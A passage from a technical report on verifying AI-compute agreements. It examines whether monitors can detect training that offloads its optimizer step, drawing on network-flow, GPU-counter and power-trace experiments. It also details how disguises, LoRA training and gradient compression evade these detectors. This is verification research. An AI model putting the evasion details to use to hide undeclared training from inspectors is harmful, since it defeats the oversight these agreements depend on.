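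Taps and recomputation depend on a boundary around the monitored machines, with a tap on every link that crosses it. For machines that only serve customers, Cankaya suggests a separate boundary around each pod of a few hundred accelerators. The heavy traffic between accelerators then stays inside, and only prompts, answers and occasional file transfers cross. In large training runs, pods constantly exchange gradients, so the verifier would have to either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or sample the links between pods.

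The boundary also determines whether offloading to host CPUs matters. If it encloses complete servers, it includes both the CPUs and the accelerators, so the verifier can check whether declared work accounts for the data entering and leaving without knowing which processor performed the optimizer step. If the rule covers only the accelerators, the host link is part of the boundary, and network taps cannot monitor it. Much of the existing work does not address this case. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave CPUs to further research.

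## Ordinary transfers that resemble offloading

The fourth premise is that a verifier can tell offloading from ordinary traffic. Serving a model, saving copies of it and running declared training all move large amounts of data over the same links, sometimes far more than an offloaded optimizer step does. No single feature distinguishes offloading from these transfers. Some combinations of features distinguish training from serving, but not declared training from undeclared training.

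Under ZeRO-Offload, a moved optimizer step has four features that a verifier could look for:

- **Equal volume.** In the reference case, 140 GB leaves the accelerators and 140 GB returns.
- **Fixed size.** Every step moves the same amount.
- **Regular period.** The transfer repeats with every step, here every 4.1 seconds.
- **Match to the parameter count.** Each direction carries 2 bytes per parameter.

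### Attention caches

When a language model reads a prompt, it computes "keys" and "values" for every token in every layer, and it needs them again for each token it writes. Servers keep them in a KV cache to avoid repeating the work. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives the size of the cache in bytes as:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per value

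KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key vector. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, so its keys and values take up 328 KB per token, or 1.3 GB for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.

KV caches soon fill a GPU's memory, so many servers move them to CPU memory and load them back when a conversation continues or someone asks about the same document again. The GPU usually receives much more data than it sends out. The two volumes would be equal only if each cache went out once and came back once. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* analyzes ChatGPT conversations in which a message and its reply average 240 tokens together, while the median turn reuses over 3,200 earlier tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, those tokens would amount to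 about 79 MB sent out and 1 GB loaded back. For questions about books and film scripts, the median document has 57,000 tokens, so a question of a dozen tokens would load 19 GB.

Cache loads can keep the link busy while the GPU waits. *Strata* (2025) found that loading the cache for 8,192 tokens used only about 22% of PCIe 5.0's rated speed, because servers store caches in small blocks. In the tests with ChatGPT conversations, the GPUs drew 28% of their rated power on average. Heavy traffic into a GPU that draws little power therefore points to cache loading more than to training.

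Large services often read prompts on one group of servers (prefill) and write the answers on another (decode). The cache then crosses the network once, in one direction. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calculates that 512 H200 GPUs reading prompts of 32,000 tokens for the MiniMax-M2.5 model would send out 3.8 Tbit/s. That is 0.93 GB/s per GPU, 28 times the rate at which each chip in the reference case sends gradients. Newer models with smaller caches need much less. Ring-2.5-1T would need about 170 Gbit/s, or 42 MB/s per GPU, which is close to the 33 MB/s of gradients in the reference case.

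Smaller caches also make it practical to put the two groups in different data centers. In the paper's main example, 32 GPUs at a prefill site send an average of 13 Gbit/s to another site, or 51 MB/s per GPU. Cankaya estimated 375 KB/s per GPU for text sent to customers. A prefill site could therefore send out more data per GPU than a site sending its gradients away for an optimizer step. But the prefill site would receive mainly prompts, and the site receiving its caches would send out mainly text, so neither would have heavy traffic in both directions unless each did prefill for the other.

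Cache transfers can also resemble gradient transfers in their fine timing. Some systems send the cache only after prefill ends, while others send each layer's part as soon as it is ready (*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, 2026). *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) timed the second method with a 235-billion-parameter model. For a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, each layer took 2.3 milliseconds to compute, and its cache took 0.7 milliseconds to send. This produces regular pulses, much like gradients leaving during a backward pass.

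Over longer periods these transfers stop resembling offloading, because the size of each one depends on the prompt. Some services resend the whole cache at every turn of a conversation, so successive transfers grow. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) notes that the size also depends little on the parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 has about ten times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, but its cache for the same prompt is a fifth of the size.

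### Weights kept in host memory

Starting a server for the reference model loads 140 GB of weights, the same amount that returns after an offloaded optimizer step. The server normally loads the weights once, but one without enough memory to hold the whole model has to load them repeatedly.

This is common with mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. Experts account for over 90% of the parameters in many recent open models, according to *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026). The experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B take up 58 GB (*IsoMoE*, 2026), too much for a 48 GB graphics card. The server can keep them in CPU memory and fetch each one when a token is routed to it.

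The volume depends on the text and on the stage of the work. Prefill handles many tokens together and uses most of the experts, so nearly all 58 GB may need to cross to the GPU. When the model writes one token for one user, it uses about 3.3 billion parameters, or 6.6 GB, and some of those are already on the GPU. *TriMoE* (2026) describes systems that keep the most popular experts there permanently. Even so, these transfers often take most of the server's time. *DALI* (2026) reports that they took over 60% of the time in one system for personal computers, and *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (2025) found that they took most of the time on an H100.

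Fetched weights travel only from the CPU to the GPU, because the CPU's copy is still valid and the GPU can discard its own after use. In an alternative design, the CPU runs the missing experts. The GPU sends it the activations and receives results of the same size, so traffic is roughly equal in both directions. The volume varies with the number of tokens and is much smaller than that of the weights when there are few tokens.

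### Checkpoints and offloaded activations

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state from which it can resume after a failure. The reference model's checkpoint is 840 GB. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), saving a checkpoint of this size stops training for 30 to 60 seconds, or for less than a second if the software copies the data in the background. Like offloading traffic, checkpoints recur after a set number of steps and have a fixed size that corresponds to the parameter count, but they travel only outward unless the run has to restart.

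If the optimizer state is already in CPU memory, a full checkpoint does not have to cross the host link. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes such a system for reinforcement learning with a 125-billion-parameter model. Every 15 steps, the system writes 923 GB from CPU memory to the same server's disk in about 70 seconds.

Activation offloading looks more like a moved optimizer step, because equal volumes cross in both directions in every training step, and those volumes stay constant if every batch has the same shape. Google's *Leveraging CPU memory for faster, cost-efficient TPU LLM training* (2026) reports that offloading activations shortened the fine-tuning of a 28-billion-parameter model by 10% compared with recomputing them. It did not speed up the versions with 3 and 9 billion parameters, because recomputing was faster than transferring.

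The volume of activations moved can happen to be close to the size of a model's gradients. In PyTorch's tests, the software moved up to 28.8 GB of activations for Qwen3 14B, and a full set of 16-bit gradients for 14 billion parameters is 28 GB. Changing the length of the text would change the volume of activations but not the size of the gradients.

### New weights for generation servers

In Yao and He's reinforcement learning system, the trainer sends about 260 GB of new weights to six text-generating copies of the model after every step. The network could deliver that to one server in 0.7 seconds, but gathering, converting and loading the weights brought the average update to 18.6 seconds in a live run. Each step lasted between 1,137 and 1,690 seconds because the trainer had to wait for enough usable answers.

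The generators returned about 39 million tokens per batch to the trainer, or roughly 156 MB at 4 bytes per token. They also sent a record of which experts had processed each token, so that the trainer could use the same ones, and this added 37 GB.

The same kind of update can look very different in other systems. Licker and colleagues sent the weights of a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating GPUs in 1.2 seconds, and they cite 10 to 100 seconds for earlier systems. Because their transfer uses RDMA, the receiving servers' software logs might not record it, although the network cards' counters would.

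The route the weights take also varies. The system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) sends them from GPU to GPU without storing them in CPU memory. *RLBoost* (2025) first copies them to CPU memory, and each generation server fetches them when it is ready, so the network traffic is irregularly timed. Sending only the changed weights can cut the volume by a factor of up to about 100, according to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026).

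These transfers are now routine at large scale. The company Reflection trained its Beam model with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, so a full copy of its 16-bit weights is about 1 TB.

### Comparing the four features

| Transfer | Equal both ways | Fixed size | Regular period | Matches parameter count |
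|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved optimizer step | yes | yes | yes | yes, 2 bytes each way |
| Caches kept in CPU memory | rarely, mostly inward | no | no | no |
| Caches sent from prefill to decode | no, one way | no | no | no |
| Loading a model once | no, inward | yes | no | yes |
| Streaming a whole model for serving | no, inward | yes | often | yes |
| Streaming experts for serving | no, inward | no | no | no |
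| Saving checkpoints | no, outward | yes | yes | yes, about 12 bytes |
| Offloading activations | yes | if batches have the same shape | yes | only by accident |
| New weights for generators | no, mostly outward from the trainer | if complete | roughly | yes |

Each feature of offloading traffic also occurs in ordinary traffic. Even a fixed size and a regular period together don't distinguish offloaded activations from checkpoints, because both kinds of transfer have them.

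Traffic that is equal in both directions and also matches the parameter count is better evidence of training than traffic with only one of these features, since no kind of serving in the table normally has both. Training produces a new gradient for every parameter in every step, but serving does not change the weights, so the GPU does not need to send back data the size of the model. If both features appear repeatedly, the verifier has good evidence of training, although even rare coincidences can cause false alarms when there are many links to check.

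However, some declared training has all four features. *SparseRL-Sync* describes systems in which the same GPUs alternate between generating text and training. If an operator moved the optimizer state and 32-bit weights to CPU memory during generation and brought them back for training, every step of the reference case would transfer 840 GB in each direction. The GPUs would still perform the whole optimizer step.

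The absence of a feature does not rule out offloading either. *MegaTrain*'s traffic, for instance, is three times as heavy inward as outward.

Changes in transfer volume over time can help distinguish activation offloading from optimizer offloading when the total volume does not. In the Olmo-core run whose batch grew about 24-fold, the volume per step from offloading activations would have grown by the same factor, while the volume from offloading the optimizer step would have stayed constant.

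### An inference server that streams its weights

Suppose an operator declares that a GPU is serving the reference model with all the weights in CPU memory. Each pass through the model copies 140 GB to the GPU, which takes 2.6 seconds at the 53 GB/s that the Olmo-core developers measured. The incoming traffic arrives at regular intervals, and its size is fixed and exactly matches the parameter count. Byte counts alone cannot distinguish it from updated weights arriving from an optimizer step on the CPU.

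Outgoing traffic better distinguishes inference from training. A server generating answers for 1,000 users at once produces 1,000 tokens per pass. Moving their new cache entries to CPU memory sends out 328 MB, far less than the 140 GB of a set of gradients. Reading older entries back adds only to incoming traffic. *FlashOffloading* (2026) puts the cache for a million-token sequence at 10 to 100 GB for typical models.

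Prefill could produce more outgoing data, but filling 140 GB would take about 427,000 new prompt tokens in a single pass. One GPU would need two and a half minutes to process them at the reference chips' speed. An operator who summarizes long documents in bulk might do this, but the volume would vary with the documents.

Training is harder to detect if the GPU runs only forward passes and other accelerators use its activations to train the model. Sending the input of every layer would take 1.3 MB per token, four times as much as the cache. Declared serving with cache offloading would account for at most 328 KB of outgoing data per new token, so a verifier who knew how many tokens the server had processed could tell it apart from training. Without a trustworthy token count, the same volume could come from four times as much serving.

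The contents of the traffic would distinguish serving from training more directly, because serving loads the same weights in every pass, while training loads slightly different ones after every step. If the weights came from another machine in identical blocks, a tap that hashed the blocks would record the same hashes repeatedly during serving. Cankaya notes that activations, caches and gradients also identify individual computations very well. The verifier can't check contents on the host link, where taps are impractical and only byte counts are available.

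### Declared training with ordinary CPU offloading

In the second case, the operator declares both the training and the offloading. The traffic really is offloading, and the verifier has to check whether it fits the declaration and where the data goes.

A declaration of "CPU offloading" is too vague because the optimizer update may run on either the CPU or the GPUs. In the workflow that Liaw and Chen describe, the GPU receives each layer's weights, sends activations to CPU memory and later retrieves them, and sends out gradients. The CPU then runs Adam. Yao and He's system also keeps weights, gradients and optimizer state in CPU memory, but the GPUs perform the update. Its optimizer, Muon, stores one running average for most weights, where Adam stores two, but needs much more arithmetic.

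Each of the eight training GPUs has about 184 GB of this data in CPU memory. If all of it is transferred at full precision, each GPU receives roughly 180 GB during each update and sends back 120 GB of new weights and averages. Under ZeRO-Offload, the same model would need about 31 GB each way per GPU. A verifier who expected ZeRO-Offload would see several times more traffic than predicted, even though the CPU was doing less of the work.

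Ordinary software improvements can also change the volume of traffic. An early version of Yao and He's system copied about 63 GB of gradients per GPU to CPU memory for every portion of the batch. They changed it to add up most of the gradients on the GPU and copy them once per step, which made training about two and a half times as fast. The operator of such a system would have to update the declaration when the software changed, or the verifier would see an unexplained fall in traffic.

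Declared offloading can also make undeclared offloading hard to detect. Suppose the reference model's operator declares that it offloads the input of every layer, which sends out 5.2 TB per step. If it also offloaded the optimizer step without declaring it, the gradients would raise outgoing traffic by less than 3%. PCIe's packet headers alone add 5 to 10%, so the verifier would have to predict traffic very precisely to notice the difference. Timing might help, because in the simplest schedule the new weights return after the backward pass, when no activations are being transferred. This pattern would be harder to see in systems that overlap the two transfers.

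The verifier can learn where the data goes by comparing traffic on the host link with traffic on the network. Yao and He's GPUs would exchange about 2.4 TB per step with CPU memory, all of which should stay inside one server. That server's declared network traffic is much smaller, and consists mainly of new weights sent to the generators and batches coming back. An extra 2.4 TB of network traffic per step would suggest that the offloaded data was going to a different machine. In a larger cluster, servers also exchange gradients, so the verifier would need flow records to check that every destination was declared. The verifier could also use those records to detect an undeclared server receiving complete copies of the weights.

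Traffic on the link is evidence of a transfer, but what the transfer means depends on the declaration. 140 GB arriving at the GPU every few seconds fits a server declared to keep its weights in CPU memory. If another 140 GB leaves each time, the traffic fits declared training with the optimizer step on the CPU. Neither pattern fits a server declared to hold its whole model on the GPU, and a verifier who saw either one there would have grounds to ask for an explanation.

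## Experiments on recognising training from traffic and telemetry

The previous section compared transfers based on how the systems work and how much data they move. Until recently, few experiments had tested whether a verifier can tell training from other work in practice. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still labeled its list of measurable differences between training and inference "speculative". Researchers have since recognized training from GPU counters and electrical power with 97 to 98% accuracy, and reconstructed known training jobs from network traffic. These results support the fourth premise for undisguised training. None of these experiments moved the optimizer step to an ungoverned processor, so detection of that move remains untested.

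### Rebuilding training jobs from network flows

Traffic in an ordinary cloud data center is predictable in total but random in detail. In language model training, the model's design and the way it is divided among the chips determine which chips exchange data, how much and in what order, according to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026). An observer with records of which chips sent data to which others, how much and when, can therefore work out what job produced the traffic.

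Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, did this on a platform where customers rent machines for training. The provider knows which machines each customer has rented, but not which jobs run on them. Its switches copy parts of the packets to a separate server, which keeps the flow records. The system then works in three stages:

1. **Grouping GPUs into jobs.** If two GPUs in different servers exchange any data, the system puts them in the same group. Switches cannot see traffic inside a server, so GPUs that share a server may end up in different groups. The system therefore merges groups that cover exactly the same servers.
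2. **Finding out how each job is divided.** In data parallelism, GPUs hold copies of the same part of the model and combine their gradients at the end of each step. In pipeline parallelism, they hold different layers and pass activations along. For each pair of GPUs, the system looks for abrupt changes in the intervals between flows, which mark the boundaries between steps. It then counts the different flow sizes within a step. A single size indicates pipeline parallelism, and several sizes indicate data parallelism, because the software splits gradients into unequal pieces. A final check corrects errors: if A combines gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same set.
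3. **Rebuilding the timeline.** Each step ends with a burst of gradient traffic, so the end of the burst marks the end of the step. The system counts the gaps between transfers as computation.

The system found 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the platform's internal users helped confirm the result. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, one minute of records was enough to classify every communicating pair correctly, though accuracy was 96% without the final check. In another test with 1,024 GPUs, the rebuilt timeline differed from the training software's own records by less than 0.3%.

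The timeline would give a verifier the step boundaries they need to infer a model's size from its traffic. A 0.3% error in the reference case's 4.1-second step would be about 12 milliseconds.

But the conditions were favorable, since users cooperated and supplied the correct answers, and nobody tried to disguise a job. The platform is dedicated to training, so the tests did not show whether the system could tell training from other work. Its grouping rule would also group prefill and decode servers that exchange caches. The later stages might distinguish serving from training because serving lacks regular steps, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a harder task as an open research problem: showing from the data exchanged between chips that a cluster ran only its declared work.

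Alibaba Cloud uses a similar method on a larger scale, in a cloud with over 40,000 GPUs. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses regular bursts of traffic to infer which network connections belong to the same training job, and then uses the result to locate network faults. Its errors come mainly from faults in the NVLink and PCIe connections inside servers, which it cannot observe.

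Offloading the optimizer step to host CPUs would barely change such flow records. The GPUs would still combine their gradients over the network, and LLMPrism would count the pause during the CPUs' update as computation. But if the update ran on another machine and the traffic passed through a monitored switch, the same grouping rule would connect that machine with the job from a single flow.

### Nine counters, one reading a second

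Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognize training from inside the server, on the assumption that the prover cannot falsify the readings. They read nine NVML counters once a second:

- GPU utilization and memory utilization
- memory in use
- power and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- PCIe traffic sent and received

They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

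The researchers divided the records into 30-second windows starting every 15 seconds and calculated 166 features for each, such as averages, variability and signs of repetition. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. On runs it had not learned from, it classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognized 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and mistook 3.06% of other windows for training (its false-positive rate).

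The classifier also transferred well to new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, it recognized undisguised work on the ninth with at least 99.4% accuracy.

A single snapshot of the GPU's activity would not have been enough to recognise training. A standard way to describe a workload is by how much arithmetic it does for each byte it reads from memory. On an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations fell within the range for training on this measure. They included programs that process prompts, which do much the same arithmetic as the forward pass in training. The classifier therefore relies on how the readings change over time.

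The tests did not include servers answering many users at once, which Rahman and Tajdari list as a notable gap. Such servers produce the heavy cache traffic described earlier, so the false-positive rate could be quite different in a commercial inference cluster.

### What the counters leave open about PCIe and NVLink

Two of the nine counters measure PCIe traffic, but the paper gives no result for those two alone. The 98.2% figure is therefore not evidence that a verifier could recognise training from the host link.

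The feature list suggests that PCIe traffic had a limited role. Each counter contributes 13 basic statistics, so the two PCIe counters supply 26 of the 166 features, and their sum supplies one more. The features designed to detect repetition use GPU utilization, power and memory. None measures whether PCIe traffic recurs at regular intervals, although this is one of the four characteristics of an offloaded optimizer step. Even if one did, readings taken once a second would miss most of the short bursts.

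The role of NVLink is also uncertain. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognize the NVLink traffic of training on several GPUs. But NVLink throughput is not among the nine counters, so the classifier could have detected this traffic only indirectly, for instance through its effect on power or utilization. Their explanation for the high accuracy measured on multi-GPU training is a conjecture.

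*NVBleed* (2025) provides separate evidence that NVLink activity reveals something about the workload producing it. The paper used a spy program to monitor a single NVLink connection that another program was using, and inferred from the measurements which of ten models the other program was training. All ten models were being trained, so the experiment does not show whether NVLink traffic can distinguish training from inference.

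### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which they devised new ways of disguising training and then retrained the classifier to detect them. The 20 resulting families of disguise included changing how hard the GPU works, using less memory, mixing training with other work and imitating other programs. To estimate how well the classifier would detect training under a new disguise, they tested it on each family after training it on the others.

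| Disguise the classifier had not seen | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Four families using several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| Full training, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 87.4% |
| LoRA training, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 42.6% |

LoRA trains only a small number of added parameters. In the hardest case, the classifier missed more than half of the training. Once it had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected every instance of that disguise.

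Rahman and Tajdari compare the last two rows to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator, which they call a disaster scenario. But the prover could well know how the classifier works without stealing it, because two rival states would each want to inspect a classifier before agreeing to its use on their data centers.

None of the 20 families moves part of the training step to ungoverned processors, so the tests give no detection rate for this. If only the optimizer step moved, the GPU would still run the forward and backward passes and use nearly as much energy as before. The classifier would probably still recognize training, but that would not show that the optimizer step was missing. If the backward pass moved too, the GPU would run only forward passes, and its readings might look like inference.

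### Power used outside the GPU

One of the disguise experiments is indirectly relevant to offloading. In the tests with a smart plug, Rahman and Tajdari subtracted the GPU's reported power from the power drawn at the wall. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. It used 180 to 230 watts under four families of disguise that made the CPU work hard, an increase that the plug detected but the GPU's counters did not.

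An offloaded optimizer step also makes the CPU work, so the same comparison might reveal it on a small system. In Yang and Wen's example with a consumer graphics card, the CPU's updates took more than half as long as the GPU's backward pass.

In a large cluster, the effect would be much smaller. In the reference case with 256 servers, each server's CPUs would spend only 1.4% of the step on the update. If they drew an extra 150 watts during that time, the average increase would be about 2 watts, on a server whose four GPUs can draw over 2,000 watts. A meter would need to record changes within a fraction of a second to pick out the update. CPUs also prepare data and manage storage, so extra power use alone would not identify the optimizer step.

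### The optimizer update in a power trace

A faster meter can distinguish the phases of a training step on a single GPU. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Several experiments have since begun to measure this.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. A verifier could own such a probe. Their main data set has 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models in both training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Accuracy fell only to about 95% when the sampling rate was 256 times lower.

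The clearest mark of training was the optimizer update. The forward and backward passes keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but the update spends most of its time reading and writing memory, so power draw drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects this dip. The rule helped most with the disguise that was hardest to detect, in which short LoRA updates were surrounded by inference. When this disguise was absent from the classifier's training data, the classifier detected 48 to 88% of these recordings on its own and 98 to 100% with the rule.

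Moving the update to another processor would remove the activity that causes the dip. The GPU's power would also fall if it then waited for new weights, but the rule checks the frequencies in the signal so that it can ignore idle pauses. In a system like *SuperOffload*, which overlaps the update with other work, the GPU might hardly pause. The main classifier might still recognize training, because the backward pass would remain and the classifier uses features of the whole recording. In one of the disguises, the GPU performed the update in small portions, and the classifier detected every recording. But the GPU still did the whole update in that test, and every training recording in the data set contains at least one complete update, so the effect of running the update elsewhere is untested.

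The dip may also be hard to find in a large cluster that offloads nothing. Each chip in the reference case would update only 68 million parameters, which would take about 3 milliseconds at the GPU speed that Maurya and colleagues measured. The rule averages the signal over 20 milliseconds and requires a drop of at least 31%. Even if the signal fell to zero for 3 milliseconds, the average would drop by only 15%. A verifier would need to adjust the rule for large training runs or look for a different sign, such as longer pauses while chips exchange gradients.

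### False alarms when training is rare

A detector's accuracy does not say how many of its alarms are correct, because that also depends on how common training is. Suppose that 1 window in 1,000 contains undeclared training, and that Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply. Out of 100,000 windows:

- 100 contain training, and the classifier flags 99 of them (98.9%).
- 99,900 do not, and the classifier flags 3,057 of them (3.06%).

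Only 99 of the 3,156 alarms are correct, or about 3%. In the experiment, 97% were correct because most of the runs were training.

A large cluster would produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. With a new window every 15 seconds, 1,024 GPUs would produce 5.9 million windows a day. If none of the GPUs were training, about 180,000 of these would give the verifier a false alarm. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) similarly argued that when computer break-ins are rare, the false-alarm rate limits what software for detecting them can achieve.

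The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the measured rate, for half of the alarms in this example to be correct. The verifier could set the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer to catch more training, even with more false alarms.

The absence of an alarm is more informative, provided the training is undisguised. A window without an alarm then reduces the chance of training from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 88,000. But if any training would use the hardest disguise to detect, which the classifier catches 42.6% of the time, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,700. The strength of the argument that no trace means no offloading therefore depends on how often the detector catches the method a prover would use.

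### Combining many windows

Training runs last for days or months, so a verifier does not have to decide on the basis of 30 seconds. They could, for example, respond only when several separate windows all produce an alarm. If the errors in different windows were independent, this would help enormously:

| Windows that must all produce an alarm | Training flagged | Other work flagged | Correct alarms, if 1 case in 1,000 is training |
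|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 3.06% | 3% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 0.094% | 51% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 0.003% | 97% |

The errors are not independent. Neighboring windows in the experiment share half of their readings. More importantly, a server often does the same kind of work for hours, and a classifier that mistakes that work for training once will probably do so again. In the extreme case, all the false positives would come from a few servers whose work the classifier always mistakes for training. Requiring three alarms would then remove none of them, and the share of correct alarms would stay at about 3%. The experiment's 26,496 windows came from 1,396 runs, so the number of independent cases is far smaller than 26,496.

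*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether training can be recognised from a simulated power meter for a whole data centre. In large training runs, power rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange gradients. The detector searches for this rhythm in five-minute windows and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. It recognised at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Moving the optimiser step to CPUs would not remove the rhythm, because the chips would still have to exchange gradients.

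To reach a verdict on a whole run, they combine the windows as follows:

1. They compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows in which the main workload is inference. The fraction *p* is roughly the share of those windows that look at least as much like a large training run.
2. They convert *p* into a factor, 1/(2√*p*). A window that looks more like training than all 5,000 gets a factor of about 35, and an average one gets about 0.7.
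3. They multiply the factors together and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Two windows with the maximum factor are enough.

If the windows are independent, the chance that a site without a large training run ever sets off the alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at such sites, the test raised three false alarms.

Repetition also has limits when training is disguised. The most effective disguise tested, which varies the amount of work in each step, hid up to 73% of individual windows. After a day, the test had still flagged 87% of those runs. But nearly all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the test continued, because conditions within each run stayed the same and every window had the same weakness. In a small training experiment, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

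Kimpson and colleagues used a model to produce all the power data in this study and had no measurements from a real data center. Their detector searches only for rhythms that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. That range excludes the reference case's 4.1-second steps and the steps at Alibaba, which typically take about 30 seconds. A verifier could search for slower rhythms but would need to analyze longer stretches of data.

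False alarms could also be more persistent at a real site than in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power-management system of a single A100 produces its own regular oscillation whenever the load varies. Groups of servers that only read prompts, or that process large batches of documents, may also work in a steady rhythm. A site with such signals could set off the alarm day after day without training anything. Kimpson and colleagues suggest calibrating the detector on records from the same site when it is known not to be training, and listing the regular signals its equipment produces. The verifier would need access to the site to make that list, and a prover who knew its contents could try to make training resemble one of the listed signals.

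## Gradient compression: fewer bytes for the same update

The earlier estimates for an offloaded optimizer step assumed that gradients and weights cross at full size, which is 140 GB in each direction per step in the reference case. The most direct compression methods still compute a gradient for every parameter in every step but send it in a shorter form. On models of up to a billion parameters, they have cut traffic by a factor of up to 85 with little loss of quality. This seriously challenges the fifth premise, that compression cannot make the traffic negligible without spoiling the training. But many of these methods shrink only the gradients, and an offloaded optimizer step also has to send weights back.

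### Quantization, sparsification and low-rank factorization

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Using 4 bits per gradient entry instead of 16 would reduce the reference case's 140 GB to 35 GB, and using one bit would reduce it to 8.75 GB. One bit records only an entry's sign, so many entries must share one magnitude. *Maximizing Communication Efficiency for Large-scale Training via 0/1 Adam* (2022) points out that Adam then loses its separate scaling for each parameter. Lossless compression saves much less. *ZipCCL* (2026) uses the fact that gradients, weights and activations roughly follow a bell curve, and it cut communication time by a factor of at most 1.35 on 64 GPUs.

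Sparsification sends only the largest entries. Sending 1% of them gives less than 100-fold compression because the receiver also needs their positions. In the reference case, the 700 million 16-bit values take up 1.4 GB. Using one bit per parameter to mark whether it was sent would add 8.75 GB. If the positions are scattered at random, even the best possible encoding of them needs about 0.7 GB, which brings the total to 2.1 GB and the compression ratio to 67.

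Low-rank factorization treats a layer's gradient as a matrix with m rows and n columns. If every row is close to a combination of the same r patterns, the product of two thin matrices, P (m × r) and Q (n × r, turned on its side), approximates the whole. The sender then transmits r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, a rank r of 41 gives 100-fold compression. *PowerSGD* (2019) made this practical by finding the two matrices cheaply:

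1. Multiply the gradient by the Q from the previous step to get a new P.
2. Adjust the columns of P so that they are perpendicular and have length one.
3. Multiply the gradient, turned on its side, by P to get a new Q.
4. Send P and Q, which the receiver multiplies together.

### Error feedback

Leaving out part of every gradient can ruin training. Gruntkowska, Tovmasyan and colleagues (2025), in *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends*, cite an example with only three simple bowl-shaped functions in which compressed training moves ever further from the solution. The usual remedy is error feedback:

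1. The sender adds the error stored from earlier steps to the new gradient.
2. It compresses the sum and sends the result.
3. It stores the difference between the sum and what it sent.

Suppose a model has two parameters, their gradients are 10 and 3 in every step, and the sender transmits only the larger entry.

| Step | Gradient plus stored error | Sent | New stored error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 3 | 10, 0 | 0, 3 |
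| 2 | 10, 6 | 10, 0 | 0, 6 |
| 3 | 10, 9 | 10, 0 | 0, 9 |
| 4 | 10, 12 | 0, 12 | 10, 0 |
| 5 | 20, 3 | 20, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without error feedback, the second parameter would never change. With it, the receiver has 50 and 12 after five steps, compared with true totals of 50 and 15, and the sender still holds the missing 3.

*From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge even with error feedback, and proposes a correction. Stronger feedback can also raise the loss. In tests of a related method on a 45-million-parameter model, *Orth-Dion* (2026) reports a loss of 2.98 with a feedback setting of 0.1 and 3.29 with the full setting of 1.

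Adam causes a further problem because it also averages the squares of the gradients. As *1-bit Adam* (2021) explains, the errors cancel in a sum but not in a sum of squares. In the example, the second parameter's true squares add up to 5 × 9 = 45, but the receiver gets a single 12, whose square is 144. Adam would therefore divide that parameter's updates by too large a number.

In *SCAPE*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 345-million-parameter model normally for 10,000 steps with AdamW, the common variant of Adam, then began sending only the largest 10% of gradient entries. Because the other entries were delayed, the model quickly fell behind an uncompressed run, then slowly caught up. The gap was much smaller with AdamS, a newer optimizer that replaces the history of squared gradients with the square of its running average of gradients.

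The sender also has to keep the stored error in memory, where it usually takes up 4 bytes per parameter. To save GPU memory, Zheng and colleagues keep it in CPU memory and fetch it every step. Reading it and writing it back moves 8 bytes per parameter across the host link, twice the traffic of ZeRO-Offload. Compressing network traffic can therefore increase the traffic between GPUs and CPUs.

### What language models tolerate

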